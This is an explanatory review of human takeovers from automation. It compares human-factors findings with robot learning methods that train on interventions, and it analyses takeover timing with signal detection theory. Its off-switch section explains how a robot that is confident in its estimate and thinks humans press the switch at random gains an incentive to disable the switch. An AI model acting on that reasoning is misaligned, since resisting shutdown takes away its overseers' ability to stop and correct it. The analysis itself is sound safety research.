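# When human operators take over from automation, and what learning algorithms assume about it

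## Taking over from automation as a decision

In supervisory control, a person monitors automation and acts only when needed. Examples include safety drivers in self-driving cars, operators in chemical plant control rooms, people who oversee robots, and programmers who watch an AI agent edit their files. They go for long stretches without acting, then take over control from the automation. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have spent decades asking why people take over when they do.

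Machine learning researchers came to the same question later and for a different reason. They train robots on records of takeovers, which they call interventions, and to do so they need to assume something about what a takeover means. They usually assume that the person took over because the automation's action was worth less than the person's own by too large a margin. Much of the older research gives reason to doubt that people decide this way.

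Supervisory control began in remote handling. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, wanted machines that could do complicated jobs on the moon on command from earth, because the signal delay makes it hard to steer a mechanical hand directly. By 1984, when Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* reported on a US National Research Council workshop, the term also covered aircraft, ships, oil and chemical processing, power generation and factory robots. The workshop's experts saw the same cycle in all of these, in which the person plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes where necessary, and learns from the result.

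That report uses "intervening" broadly, to mean breaking into the automatic control loop. An operator may do this to handle an emergency by hand, to stop one task and start another, or to carry out maintenance. Only the emergency implies that something went wrong. In Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example, an elevator operator sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button while the doors are closing. The door mechanism is working properly, but it cannot detect the approaching passenger.

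### A person, a robot arm and a peg

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a laboratory version of the same job. A program uses camera images to steer a robot arm as it tries to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. A person watches and can take control with a 3D mouse, a hand controller for moving things in space. When they don't like what the arm is doing, they steer it for a few steps and then release it. This can happen several times in one attempt.

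Driving fits the pattern closely, and Luo and colleagues make the comparison, describing a safety driver who watches the car and slams on the brakes just before a collision. Process control fits too, but the delays are longer and operators can't see the process the way the person with the mouse can see the peg. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, describes operators whose job is to check that the automatic system is working and, if it isn't, to take over or call someone more experienced. Manual operators may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before they are due to take control, to get a feel for what the plant is doing. An operator who has only been monitoring and has to act fast has very little information to act on.

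So the decision has two steps. The chapter *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* treats the operator as mainly a monitor because the operator has to estimate the state of the system before judging whether it needs human skill. With the peg, the estimate takes almost no effort, since the arm is either over the hole or it isn't, but in a refinery it may be most of the work.

### Takeovers, takeover requests and alarms

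People often use "taking over" for three acts that call for different judgements.

The person with the 3D mouse decides when to take over, without an alarm or other prompt. *HG-DAgger* (2018) is an early learning method that works this way: the human expert takes control when they think it necessary and keeps it until they hand it back. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger sample of such takeovers, from eight people who already knew how to steer robots remotely. Each person watched a simulated arm through two camera views as it learned three tasks, and took control when they judged that it was failing or making no progress. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 logged steps, some 40,000 of them from human corrections.

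With a takeover request, a signal asking the person to assume control, the automation picks the moment instead of the person. In *TimelyDAgger* (2026), a robot picks up a cable, hands it over and inserts the connector into a board, and a program requests help when a score crosses a threshold. If the expert takes over late, the program lowers the threshold so that the next request comes earlier. The expert still contributes skill, but the timing of the request reflects the program's estimate of trouble and gives little information about the expert's. Some methods give the person no choice about when to take over. SafeDAgger, an earlier algorithm described in *TubeDAgger* (2025), trains a "doubt" model to predict whether the robot's next action will stray too far from the expert's. If the predicted distance exceeds a fixed limit, the expert has control.

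An alarm signals a condition but does not itself transfer control. The operator has to decide whether to believe it and whether to look at another display, phone a colleague, take over, or ignore it. Bainbridge thought that plants could not do without alarms, because studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She then asked who would notice when the alarm system itself stopped working properly.

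Methods like HG-DAgger and RLIF use unprompted takeovers as data, while methods in which the robot requests help use the responses to those requests. Responses to alarms have no category of their own, so a takeover prompted by a buzzer is logged as an ordinary takeover unless the designers also recorded the buzzer. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that engineers can select and weight intervention records after collection regardless of who requested help. That is reasonable if the aim is to copy good corrections, since a skilled insertion is worth copying whoever started it, but much less so if the timing of the takeover is supposed to carry information about the person's opinion.

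### How a learner uses a takeover

The learner is the AI policy that the person supervises, and it trains on the takeovers. Five terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies using rewards, describe what happens to it.

A state is the situation at one moment, here the position of the arm and the peg as the cameras show them. An action is what the arm does next, such as moving two millimetres left. A policy is a rule that picks an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. A reward is a number that the designer attaches to what happens, for instance 1 when the peg is in and 0 at every other step. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

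Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E is the expected value, r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward for the next step, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In the peg task, with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 only for success, a move that leads to insertion ten steps later has a value of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. A clumsier move that scrapes the rim and leads to insertion after thirty steps has a value of about 0.74. When only success is rewarded, the action value mostly measures how soon success will come, as Teegavarapu and colleagues point out. The value gap is the action value of what the person would do minus that of what the automation does. If the person would have made the good move and the arm makes the clumsy one, the gap is about 0.16. The value-threshold assumption is that a person takes over when this gap exceeds a fixed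 amount, exactly or with some noise.

Teegavarapu and colleagues model when a human overseer intervenes separately from how they intervene. A gating model gives the probability g of a takeover at each moment, and the person's own policy describes what they do once they have control. The arm's behavior is a mixture of the two policies, following the person with probability g and the learner with probability 1 − g.

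Learning methods differ in which part of a takeover they rely on. HG-DAgger relies on how the person acts after taking over. After each round of supervised attempts, it adds the person's states and actions to a growing dataset and retrains the policy to reproduce them. This works well if the person is good at the task. But Luo and colleagues object that it is often easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. In their safety driver example, a car that copies the driver learns to brake hard just before collisions, when it should learn to avoid getting into that position.

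Their own method relies on the "when". It goes like this:

1. The current policy runs the arm while the person watches.
2. If the person takes over, the step just before the takeover gets a reward of −1. Every other step gets 0.
3. All the steps go into the dataset, including those that the person steered.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much reward as possible, which here means provoking as few takeovers as possible, and the cycle starts again.

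Nobody has to write a reward for inserting the peg. The −1 also lowers the value of earlier actions. If a takeover is certain to follow and no other comes after it, the action just before it has a value of −1 and an action ten steps earlier has a value of about −0.90, so the learner comes to avoid the actions leading up to a takeover as well as the last one. On the real robot, the policy inserted the peg every time after six rounds, which took about 20 minutes including resets. On a second task, unfolding a cloth, the success rate reached 95% after seven rounds.

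Those good results show that an expert's timing carried enough information to learn from. They are much weaker evidence of why the expert took over, because any signal that tends to come when things are going badly would push the policy in roughly the right direction, whether the expert was comparing values or was impatient.

### When taking over is a mistake

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people detect faint or uncertain signals. If an outside judge could tell at each moment whether the arm was really failing, we could use the theory to sort the person's behaviour into four outcomes.

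| | The arm is failing | The arm is doing fine |
|---|---|---|
| The person takes over | Hit | False alarm |
| The person lets it run | Miss | Correct rejection |

The RLIF labels record whether the person took over (the rows of this table) but not whether a takeover was needed (the columns). A hit and a false alarm both produce a −1, and a miss and a correct rejection both produce a 0. If the person grabs the mouse because the arm approached from an unfamiliar angle that would have worked, the learner receives a penalty for a good move. If the person looks away while the peg jams, the learner receives no penalty for jamming it. How often either happens depends partly on how much evidence the person wants before acting, which detection theorists call the criterion.

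Mistakes of this kind can harden into habits. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the two best-known habits their names. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead to failures of monitoring. Disuse is relying on it too little: neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. (They had a third term, abuse, for designers and managers who automate without regard for what it does to the operator.)

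They argued that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that these alarms often occur because whoever set the alarm didn't consider the base rate, meaning how often the fault occurs. Suppose a robot jams on 20 attempts in 1,000, and an alarm catches 19 of the 20 but also sounds on 5% of the good attempts. That makes 49 false alarms and 19 hits. An operator who gets up for every alarm finds nothing wrong about seven times in ten, so it is understandable if they start getting up less often.

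Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, recount a case of each. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. Misuse doesn't require inattention. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1982 finding by Wood that relatively inexperienced operators may hand a task to a computer even when readily available evidence shows that they do it better and faster themselves. Under the value-threshold assumption, those operators should have kept the task.

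Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where management had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. She connects this with skill. Operators want to know that they can take over adequately, she says, and a job that consists only of monitoring is boring, carries heavy responsibility, and gives no chance to stay in practice. This is one plant, and she doesn't report that anyone interviewed the operators. But if her reading is right, a learning algorithm that counted each takeover as a penalty would have been penalized repeatedly on those nights even though it was running the plant correctly.

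### What the person would have to be like

Luo and colleagues ask for fairly little. Their method needs the choice of when to intervene to correlate with how badly the policy is doing, and they concede that the formal rule they use to simulate a supervisor may not fully represent real people. Reading each takeover as a judgement about value is a stronger step. It treats the −1 as a statement that this action, in this state, was worth too much less than the person's own, and the 0 as a statement that it was not. For the person at the mouse to mean that, four things have to hold:

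- The person notices, which requires both that they are watching at that moment and that what they can see is enough to tell a bad action from a good one.
- They judge the current action, rather than the last half-minute, the whole session, or robots in general.
- They apply a steady threshold, so that a gap large enough to make them reach for the mouse early in the session is still large enough an hour later.
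- They act at once, so that the penalty lands on the action they objected to and not on whatever the arm was doing by the time their hand moved.

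## Taking over when an action is worth too little

To take over, a person has to reach for the controls, work out what state the machine has left things in, and do the job themselves for a while. A sensible overseer therefore tolerates small faults and steps in only when their own action would improve things enough to justify that effort. On this reasoning, the value-threshold assumption describes anyone who weighs effort against benefit.

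*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) illustrates this with a kitchen robot. If its arm moves quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a countertop, the person watching is likely to take control. If the jar is plastic, they are less likely to, because the worst that can happen isn't as bad. The robot makes the same movement both times, so an account based only on the movement would miss this difference, while one that includes the value at stake predicts it.

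The assumption also lets a method learn from the time when nobody touches the controls, which is most of a supervised run. A method that learns only from corrections discards the data from that time. If people take over whenever the value gap is too large, then every moment when they leave the robot alone is evidence that the gap was small, and providing it takes them no effort. Two papers, one from 2020 and one from 2023, brought this idea into learning from takeovers, and Korkmaz and Bıyık refined it. All three keep a fixed threshold, but they differ in what they assume the person compares.

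### A line around the good-enough actions

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) proposed Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021) expanded. In EIL, the overseer regards a set of state and action combinations as good enough. While the robot stays within this set, the overseer leaves it alone, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as the robot leaves the set, the overseer takes over and steers it back. This suits driving, where many lines through a corner are acceptable.

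Spencer and colleagues tested their method on a one-tenth-scale car learning to drive along a hallway and around a sharp corner. At every step the car scores 64 short candidate paths and follows the one with the lowest score. They write the score as Q(s, a), but unlike the action value in the rest of this literature, a higher score is worse, and the score doesn't have to equal any total of future rewards.

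Each stretch of a run then puts a constraint on the score, where B is a fixed threshold:

- When the expert leaves the robot alone, its action must satisfy Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- Just before a takeover, the robot's action must satisfy Q(s, a) > B.
- When the expert is steering, the expert's action must satisfy Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′.

Spencer and colleagues set B to 0, which is an arbitrary choice because the scores can all shift up or down together. Only which side of B an action's score falls on matters. EIL uses takeovers to locate the boundary where scores equal B, called a level set, without working out how good the good actions are. Spencer and colleagues argue that learning a policy that is optimal everywhere would require asking the expert about every state, whereas finding the boundary takes far fewer answers.

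EIL allows for the expert's delay by labelling the steps just before a takeover as bad. If the car drives for 60 steps before the expert takes the controls, EIL labels the first 45 steps good enough and the last 15 bad. Fifteen steps is about three metres, which is also how far ahead the car plans. Spencer and colleagues chose that number because the car usually ends up in a bad spot after heading for it for a whole planning horizon, which is normally much longer than the expert's reaction time. The window therefore covers both the expert's reaction time and the car's gradual approach to the bad spot. A second setting can also label the first part of the expert's driving as bad, since the expert may take over somewhere undesirable, but they left it at zero for a skilled driver.

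Training turns the constraints into penalties. If the current scores give a good-enough step a cost of 0.4, the penalty is 0.4, and if the cost is −0.2, there is no penalty. For a step labelled bad, a cost of −0.2 brings a penalty of 0.2, and a cost of 0.4 brings none. After every attempt, the method adds the new steps to the old ones and refits the scores to all of them.

With a human expert at the corner, EIL needed 311 steps of expert driving before the car stopped hitting things, and HG-DAgger, which learns only from the corrections, needed 223. But the car trained with HG-DAgger weaved, and its steering was about 60% jerkier than EIL's because it had mostly copied hasty recoveries. This is decent evidence that the steps where the expert didn't intervene contain something worth learning, but poor evidence that people keep to a threshold, because Spencer and colleagues told the expert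 to intervene as consistently as possible, judging by collisions and jerkiness. They call their account a "coarse model of human intervention" and leave trust and differences between experts to later work.

EIL's threshold applies to the robot's action alone, not to the gap between that action and the expert's. Suppose the car is already sliding and will touch the wall whatever anyone does. Its action scores above B, so the EIL overseer takes over. An overseer who compared the car's action with their own would see no benefit in taking over. The two rules differ only when the expert can't get back to safety.

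### A gap, with some noise

The comparison arrives with Luo and colleagues in 2023. Their equation 5.1 gives the probability of a takeover in state s:

P(takeover | s) = β if Q_ref(s, a_person) > Q_ref(s, a_robot) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Here a_person is what the person would do, a_robot is what the robot does, δ is the gap that the person tolerates, and β is a number close to 1. If β is 0.95, the person takes over 95% of the time when the gap is larger than δ and 5% of the time when it is smaller. Luo and colleagues describe δ as the expert's confidence level. An expert with a small δ steps in over slight flaws.

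The subscript in Q_ref is there because people may judge actions better than they perform them. The person acts according to one policy but judges by the value function of another, the reference policy, which may be much better. The equation only partly captures this idea, because it still compares the robot's action with the person's own. If the person's action would score as low as the robot's, the gap is zero and the equation predicts that they won't take over.

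In their experiments, Luo and colleagues used a relative version of the rule. The simulated person takes over, again with probability β, when 0.97 × Q_ref(s, a_person) exceeds Q_ref(s, a_robot), meaning the robot's action is worth over 3% less than the person's. With the peg example's discount factor of 0.99, a delay of three steps lowers an action's value by about 3%. The real arm received ten commands a second, so three steps took three tenths of a second. An overseer who followed this rule exactly would be very impatient, grabbing the mouse whenever a move set the insertion back by longer than that.

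Equation 5.1 controls the simulated overseers in the computer experiments and supports a proof of how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. The training procedure uses only the −1 and 0 labels, not the equation. Luo and colleagues note that takeovers in simulation became rarer as the robot improved, and they take this as confirmation that takeovers under their model carry useful information about the task. Such takeovers do carry that information, but the trend is not evidence about how people behave. The simulated overseer followed the equation, so takeovers had to become rarer as the gap closed.

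The −1 goes on a single step rather than on a window of steps as in EIL. On the real arm, that step came a tenth of a second before the takeover. If the person needed half a second to react, the move they objected to came several steps earlier. The penalty still spreads back to that move, which ends up with a value of about −0.96. But the harmless moves nearby get almost the same value, and the learner can't tell them apart from one attempt. Over many attempts it can, because harmless moves also occur in runs where nobody takes over, while the bad move keeps leading to trouble. This works as long as the person's reactions are fairly regular, and it takes more data than a well-placed label would.

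### What the person expects the robot to do

In both rules so far, the overseer responds to the robot's actual action. Korkmaz and Bıyık object that a person supervising a robot usually has to decide before seeing the action, because a robot can't easily show a movement without making it. The person goes by what they believe the robot is about to do. Korkmaz and Bıyık call this belief the mental model and treat it as a policy of its own, which gives a probability to every action that the robot might take. Their rule for a takeover, when the person would do a in state s, is

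P(takeover | s, a) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

E[Q(s, a′)] is the average value of the actions that the person expects from the robot, so the first two terms make up the perceived value gap. The constant c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability (0 becomes 0.5, 1 becomes 0.84 and −1 becomes 0.16). Economists and psychologists call this a probit model. The person has a 50% chance of taking over when the perceived gap equals the effort, and the probability rises smoothly as the gap grows.

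The model also treats the person as a slightly noisy expert, who picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), so better actions are more likely but not certain. The overall chance of a takeover in a state is the average of the formula over all the actions the person might take.

That assumption also removes the need for a reward. If people choose in proportion to exp(Q), the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. If a person would choose one grip 60% of the time and another 10% of the time, the first is worth ln 6, or about 1.8, more than the second. The whole formula can therefore be written in terms of policies. The method fits two neural networks to the record of a supervised run. One represents the mental model, and the other represents the person's policy, which the robot runs afterwards. If the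 fitted model predicts a takeover and nobody takes over, training adjusts both networks. When the person does steer, the policy network also learns to copy the steering.

In the published settings, c and the standard deviation are fitting constants that make the takeover probabilities come out at a sensible size, so c can't be read as a measurement of effort. In the simulations, Korkmaz and Bıyık tuned c to keep takeovers below 30%. On the real arm, they set c to 70 and widened the normal curve to a standard deviation of 100. With those numbers, a person who expects to do exactly as well as the robot still takes over with probability Φ(−0.7), or about 0.24. The same calculation gives 0.33 for one simulated peg task.

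Of the three groups, only Korkmaz and Bıyık tested their rule against the timing of several people's takeovers. Ten participants supervised a real arm that was putting an octagonal block through a hole. They had no instructions about how often to intervene, and did so about 30 to 40% of the time. The fitted model predicted the takeovers better than always guessing "no takeover", and better than a neural network trained to classify them from earlier rounds. This supports the value-threshold assumption, but it was an easy test because neither competitor included an alternative theory of why people step in. Each participant had also first watched the robot make three attempts, which would have brought their expectations close to the truth. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model considers only the current state, though a person might wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before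 acting, and that it assumes the mental model is accurate.

### The same gap under both rules

Suppose a robot is loading glasses into a dishwasher. The person's move would be worth 5 and the robot's move is worth 3, so the value gap is 2. Let the tolerated gap δ and the effort c both be 1, let β be 0.95, and assume a standard normal curve. The gap exceeds δ, so equation 5.1 gives a takeover probability of 0.95. If the person correctly expects the robot's move, the MILE formula gives a roughly similar probability, Φ(2 − 1) = 0.84.

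Now suppose the person has watched the robot load twenty glasses without trouble, and so expects a move worth 4.5. The robot's actual move is still worth 3, so the actual gap hasn't changed and equation 5.1 still gives a takeover probability of 0.95. But the person perceives a gap of only 0.5, so the MILE formula gives Φ(0.5 − 1) = 0.31, and the person will more often than not let the robot break the glass.

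The person can also underestimate the robot. If the robot improved overnight and its move is now worth 4.5, but the person still expects 3, equation 5.1 gives 0.05 and the MILE formula gives 0.84.

| | True gap | Perceived gap | Equation 5.1 | MILE formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor move, expected | 2 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Poor move, person expects better | 2 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Decent move, expected | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
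| Decent move, person expects worse | 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.84 |

The middle two rows have the same perceived gap, so the MILE formula predicts the same behavior in both, though in one of them the glass breaks. If the formula is right, takeovers are evidence of what the overseer believed about the robot, and of the quality of the robot's actions only to the extent that the belief was correct. In principle, the fitted mental-model network could account for a mistaken belief. But a takeover alone could mean either that the person had a better move or that they expected a worse one from the robot.

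These probabilities apply to a single decision. At ten decisions a second, a takeover probability of 0.31 gives the person about a 97% chance of stepping in within one second, if each decision is an independent draw. The 5% error rate in equation 5.1 compounds in the same way. An attempt at the peg task lasts up to 50 steps, and a flawless robot would get through all 50 without a takeover only 8% of the time. A real overseer would not interrupt nine out of ten perfect attempts. The model's noise is independent from one step to the next, whereas a person who thought things looked fine a moment ago will usually still think so.

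### The off switch

An earlier theoretical paper on AI safety, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), uses the same idea. It considers a robot that wants to serve a person but isn't sure what the person wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to the person and being off is worth 0, so a rational person switches the robot off exactly when U is negative. This is a value threshold of zero, but the person compares the robot's action with nothing happening, not with an action of their own.

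Because the person's choice depends on U, the robot gains by waiting. Suppose the robot estimates that its plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the person stops the bad plan and permits the good one. If the person pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who usually chooses correctly but makes mistakes when little is at stake. The probability that this person lets the robot go ahead rises with U along an S-shaped curve much like the one in MILE. The robot then has reason to wait only if its uncertainty is large enough compared with the person's unreliability. In their example of the opposite case, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool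 should not give the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result, in which a robot facing an imperfectly rational person leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

The off-switch game shows how much depends on the value-threshold assumption. Misinterpreting takeovers in EIL or RLIF produces a worse robot, but in the off-switch game, a robot that is confident in its own estimate and thinks people press the switch for no good reason has an incentive to stop them from pressing it.

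### When nobody takes over

The clearest practical difference between the algorithms is how they treat the long stretches without a takeover. HG-DAgger discards them. EIL treats them as approval and requires every action outside the final window before a takeover to score on the acceptable side of the threshold. IWR and Sirius go further and use the robot's own actions from these stretches as examples to copy, with weights set by rules of thumb. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), Sirius also treats takeovers as evidence of how much the person trusts the robot, rather than as a judgment of one action.

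RLIF gives a step without an intervention a reward of 0, the highest that any step can earn. In their proof, Luo and colleagues shift the scale so that such a step earns 1.

In MILE, a step where the person leaves the robot alone lowers the estimate of the perceived gap by an amount that depends on c. With c = 1, a person leaves the robot alone 84% of the time when the perceived gap is 0 and 16% of the time when it is 2. Leaving the robot alone is therefore useful evidence, because it is about five times as likely with the good action as with the bad one. With c = 3, the person leaves the robot alone 99.9% and 84% of the time, so doing so is almost useless as evidence. Someone who finds it a nuisance to take over will rarely do so, even when the action is bad. This dependence on c seems right, and EIL and RLIF have nothing like it. They label the step the same way whether the controls are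 under the person's hand or across the room. None of these formulas can settle whether leaving a robot alone expresses approval, which requires evidence about people.

| | What the person judges | Threshold | Allowance for error | Meaning of an unattended step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | The robot's action | B | Last 15 steps before a takeover count as bad | Good enough |
| RLIF | The robot's action against the person's own | δ, or 3% | Wrong 5% of the time | Reward of 0, the maximum |
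| MILE | The action expected from the robot against the person's own | c | Normally distributed noise | The perceived gap was probably small |
| Off-switch game | The robot's plan against being off | 0 | None, or rare slips | The plan is worth having |

### Which later methods keep the threshold

Teegavarapu and colleagues (2026) describe it as a common assumption that people correct an action merely in reaction to how bad it is at that instant. Some newer methods keep the penalty but relax the assumption about timing. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for dexterous robot hands, spreads the penalty over several steps before the takeover. The last step gets the largest share and earlier steps get less, because they are less certain to have contributed to the takeover. This falls between RLIF, which penalizes a single step, and EIL, which penalizes a window of steps equally. Res-HIL also penalizes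 only the first few takeovers in an attempt and adds an ordinary reward for finishing the task, so that penalties from a supervisor who takes over too readily don't outweigh the reward for success.

*GAINS* (2026) challenges the assumption of a steady threshold. It starts from the premise that at high control rates, people's takeover signals arrive late and vary over time and between states. The method still treats takeovers as information about the robot, but as unreliable information. It therefore estimates a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single average, and uses a pessimistic reading of that range to guide the robot's exploration.

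Other researchers no longer infer anything from when a person takes over. Teegavarapu and colleagues report that Luo's later work adds the corrections to the training data while assuming very little about when people intervene. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the robot gets a reward of 10 for completing the task and loses 0.05 at every other step. A flag records who was in control, and the method tries to find the states in which the person is worth copying and to rely on learned action values elsewhere. This method needs a task reward, whereas the main attraction of RLIF was that it didn't.

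Teegavarapu and colleagues nearly reverse RLIF's penalty. Their method, Q-OIL, gives a bonus to the steps that the person steers, on the theory that corrections point toward promising behaviour even when they are clumsy. If this bonus spread backward to earlier steps, as RLIF's penalty does, the robot would learn to do whatever makes people take over. They prevent this by keeping two value estimates, one with the bonus and one without, and using only the second to value later steps. To simulate overseers, they also replace the value gap with a threshold on progress, so a takeover becomes likely when the robot's prospects have not improved enough over the last several steps.

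*UniIntervene* (2026) uses a similar trigger without the person. A program estimates whether the current attempt is still gaining value. When it isn't, the program guides the robot toward a more promising state stored from earlier experience. In *UniIntervene++*, a software agent likewise decides when to intervene and what correction to make, and human takeover remains as a safety backstop. The designers of these systems can choose the rule for intervening, so it doesn't need to describe how any human overseer decides.

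## Taking over when evidence of failure passes a criterion

In EIL, RLIF and MILE, the overseer already has a value for the robot's action, though that value may be wrong. None of their formulas describes how the overseer notices a problem. Someone watching a camera feed of a peg approaching a hole may see the arm tilt slightly, but slight tilts come before good insertions as well as jams. Signal detection theory starts from this ambiguity, and is not only a way to sort takeovers into hits and false alarms.

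*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, treats monitoring as signal detection. Overseers look for cues to risky or faulty behavior, and their interpretation of the cues depends on their prior beliefs and the downsides they expect from errors and interventions. Signal detection theory combines these factors in one formula.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a single number represents how bad things look to the person at the 3D mouse. While the arm is doing fine, the number averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. While the arm is failing, the average is higher and the standard deviation is the same. The difference between the two averages is the sensitivity, d'. If d' is 0, failures and normal attempts look alike. If d' is 2, an average failure looks worse than about 98% of normal attempts.

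The two ranges overlap, so the person can't catch every failure without sometimes taking over when nothing is wrong. If they lower the criterion and take over on weaker evidence, they catch more failures and produce more false alarms, but they don't get any better at telling a failure from a normal attempt.

Researchers calculate d' from the hit rate (the share of failures on which the person takes over) and the false-alarm rate (the share of normal attempts on which they take over). They convert each rate to a z score, its position on the standard normal curve, and subtract the false-alarm score from the hit score. A supervisor who takes over on 71% of failures and 7.4% of normal attempts has z scores of 0.55 and −1.45, so d' is 2. A supervisor with rates of 27% and 0.5% has z scores of −0.61 and −2.61, and d' is again 2. The second supervisor is as good as the first at telling failures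 from normal attempts, but wants more evidence before taking over.

### The best criterion

How much evidence should the person want? Let p be the base rate, here the probability that the arm is failing on a given attempt. Let B be the benefit of taking over when it is failing, and C the cost of taking over when it isn't. After seeing the evidence, the person thinks that the arm is failing with probability q. Taking over then gains, on average,

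qB − (1 − q)C

This is positive when the odds of failure, q/(1 − q), are greater than C/B. By Bayes' rule, those odds are the odds before looking, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable this evidence is from a failing arm than from a good one. So the person should take over when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (C/B)

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) gives the same rule in terms of payoffs, where B is the payoff for a hit minus the payoff for a miss, and C is the payoff for a correct rejection minus the payoff for a false alarm.

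With the two normal curves, evidence of strength x has a likelihood ratio of exp(d'x − d'²/2). The best criterion is therefore at

x = d'/2 + ln(((1 − p)/p) × (C/B)) / d'

The term d'/2 is the midpoint between the two averages, and the other term is how far the base rate and the payoffs shift the criterion from that midpoint.

Suppose that d' is 2, a needless takeover loses 1, and taking over from a failing arm gains 20. The two columns differ only in how often the arm fails.

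| | Arm fails on 2% of attempts | Arm fails on 0.2% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio needed | 2.45 | 24.95 |
| Best criterion | 1.45 | 2.61 |
| Failures caught | 71% | 27% |
| False-alarm rate | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| Takeovers in 10,000 attempts | 865 | 51 |
| Takeovers that were needed | 142 | 5 |

Most takeovers in both columns are unnecessary, even though both columns describe ideal behavior. A miss is so much worse than a false alarm that the person should take over as soon as the chance of failure passes 1 in 21, or about 5%.

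In both columns, taking over from a failing arm gains 20 and taking over from a good one loses 1. An average failure gives evidence of exactly 2, which is 7.4 times as probable from a failing arm as from a good one. If the arm fails on 2% of attempts, this evidence raises the chance of failure to 13%, and taking over gains 1.75 on average. If it fails on 0.2% of attempts, the same evidence raises the chance to only 1.5%, and taking over loses 0.69 on average. The person should therefore take over only in the 2% case, even though the arm is failing in both.

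So signal detection theory still uses a threshold on value, but the threshold applies to the expected value of taking over, given what the person can see and how often the arm fails, rather than to the true value gap. With β at 0.95, Equation 5.1 gives a takeover in 95% of these failures whatever the base rate. MILE is closer to signal detection theory because its overseer acts on an expectation, and someone who thinks failure is unlikely will expect a good action. But the MILE formula doesn't specify how evidence and base rate should change that expectation.

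Training a robot lowers its base rate of failure. If the peg robot improved from jamming on 2% of attempts to 0.2%, and the person adjusted perfectly to the new rate, a jam that looked as bad as before would be less than half as likely to lead to a takeover. RLIF would then penalize a smaller share of jams, though each jam would be just as harmful.

The formula also shows when the person's own judgement is hardly worth using. If d' is 1 instead of 2 and the arm fails on 0.2% of attempts, an ideal observer using the best criterion catches about 3 of every 1,000 failures. This observer would almost never take over, and so would look just like someone who had stopped watching.

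### Who should respond to failures

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, use expected value to decide whether a person or an automatic system should detect failures. The designer compares the expected value of each option, calculated from its probabilities of misses and false alarms, the prior probability of failure, and the values assigned to right and wrong decisions.

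Suppose an automatic monitor could stop the arm instead of the person. The monitor catches 95% of failures and also stops 5% of good attempts. The person has a d' of 2 and uses the best criterion for each failure rate. With the costs above, if the arm fails on 2% of attempts, the monitor's errors cost 69 per 1,000 attempts and the person's cost 188, so the monitor should do the job. If the arm fails on 0.2% of attempts, the monitor's errors cost 52 and the person's cost 34. The monitor still distinguishes failures from good attempts much better than the person does, but it stops 5% of good attempts however rare failures become, while the person has moved their criterion to stop fewer.

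This analysis is about who should respond to failures. It takes the person's miss and false-alarm rates as inputs, so it doesn't predict when people actually respond. The person is the better choice at a 0.2% failure rate only if they raise their criterion when failures become rare. If they kept the criterion that suited the 2% arm, their errors would produce a loss of about 85 per 1,000 attempts, and the monitor would do better.

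### Controllers who act when they expect no conflict

Some of the earliest evidence about the criterion in supervisory work comes from air traffic control. Controllers supervise pilots rather than automation, but they too watch a process that mostly runs without them and step in when they expect trouble. Bisseret (1981) compared experienced controllers with trainees and, according to *Conflict Detection in Air Traffic Control* (Stankovic, Rantanen and Ponomarenko, 2011), found that the trainees estimated the separation between aircraft more accurately. Bisseret attributed this to experienced controllers adding safety margins, because they care more about keeping the whole flow of traffic in order than about getting each estimate right.

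In 1978, Bouju asked experienced controllers to judge twelve traffic situations, six with a conflict and six without, and to say whether they would intervene. In nine situations they intended to act although they had diagnosed no conflict. Stankovic and colleagues asked fourteen licensed controllers a similar question. The controllers' average rating was 7.30 for the risk of a conflict and 9.27 for the likelihood that they would intervene.

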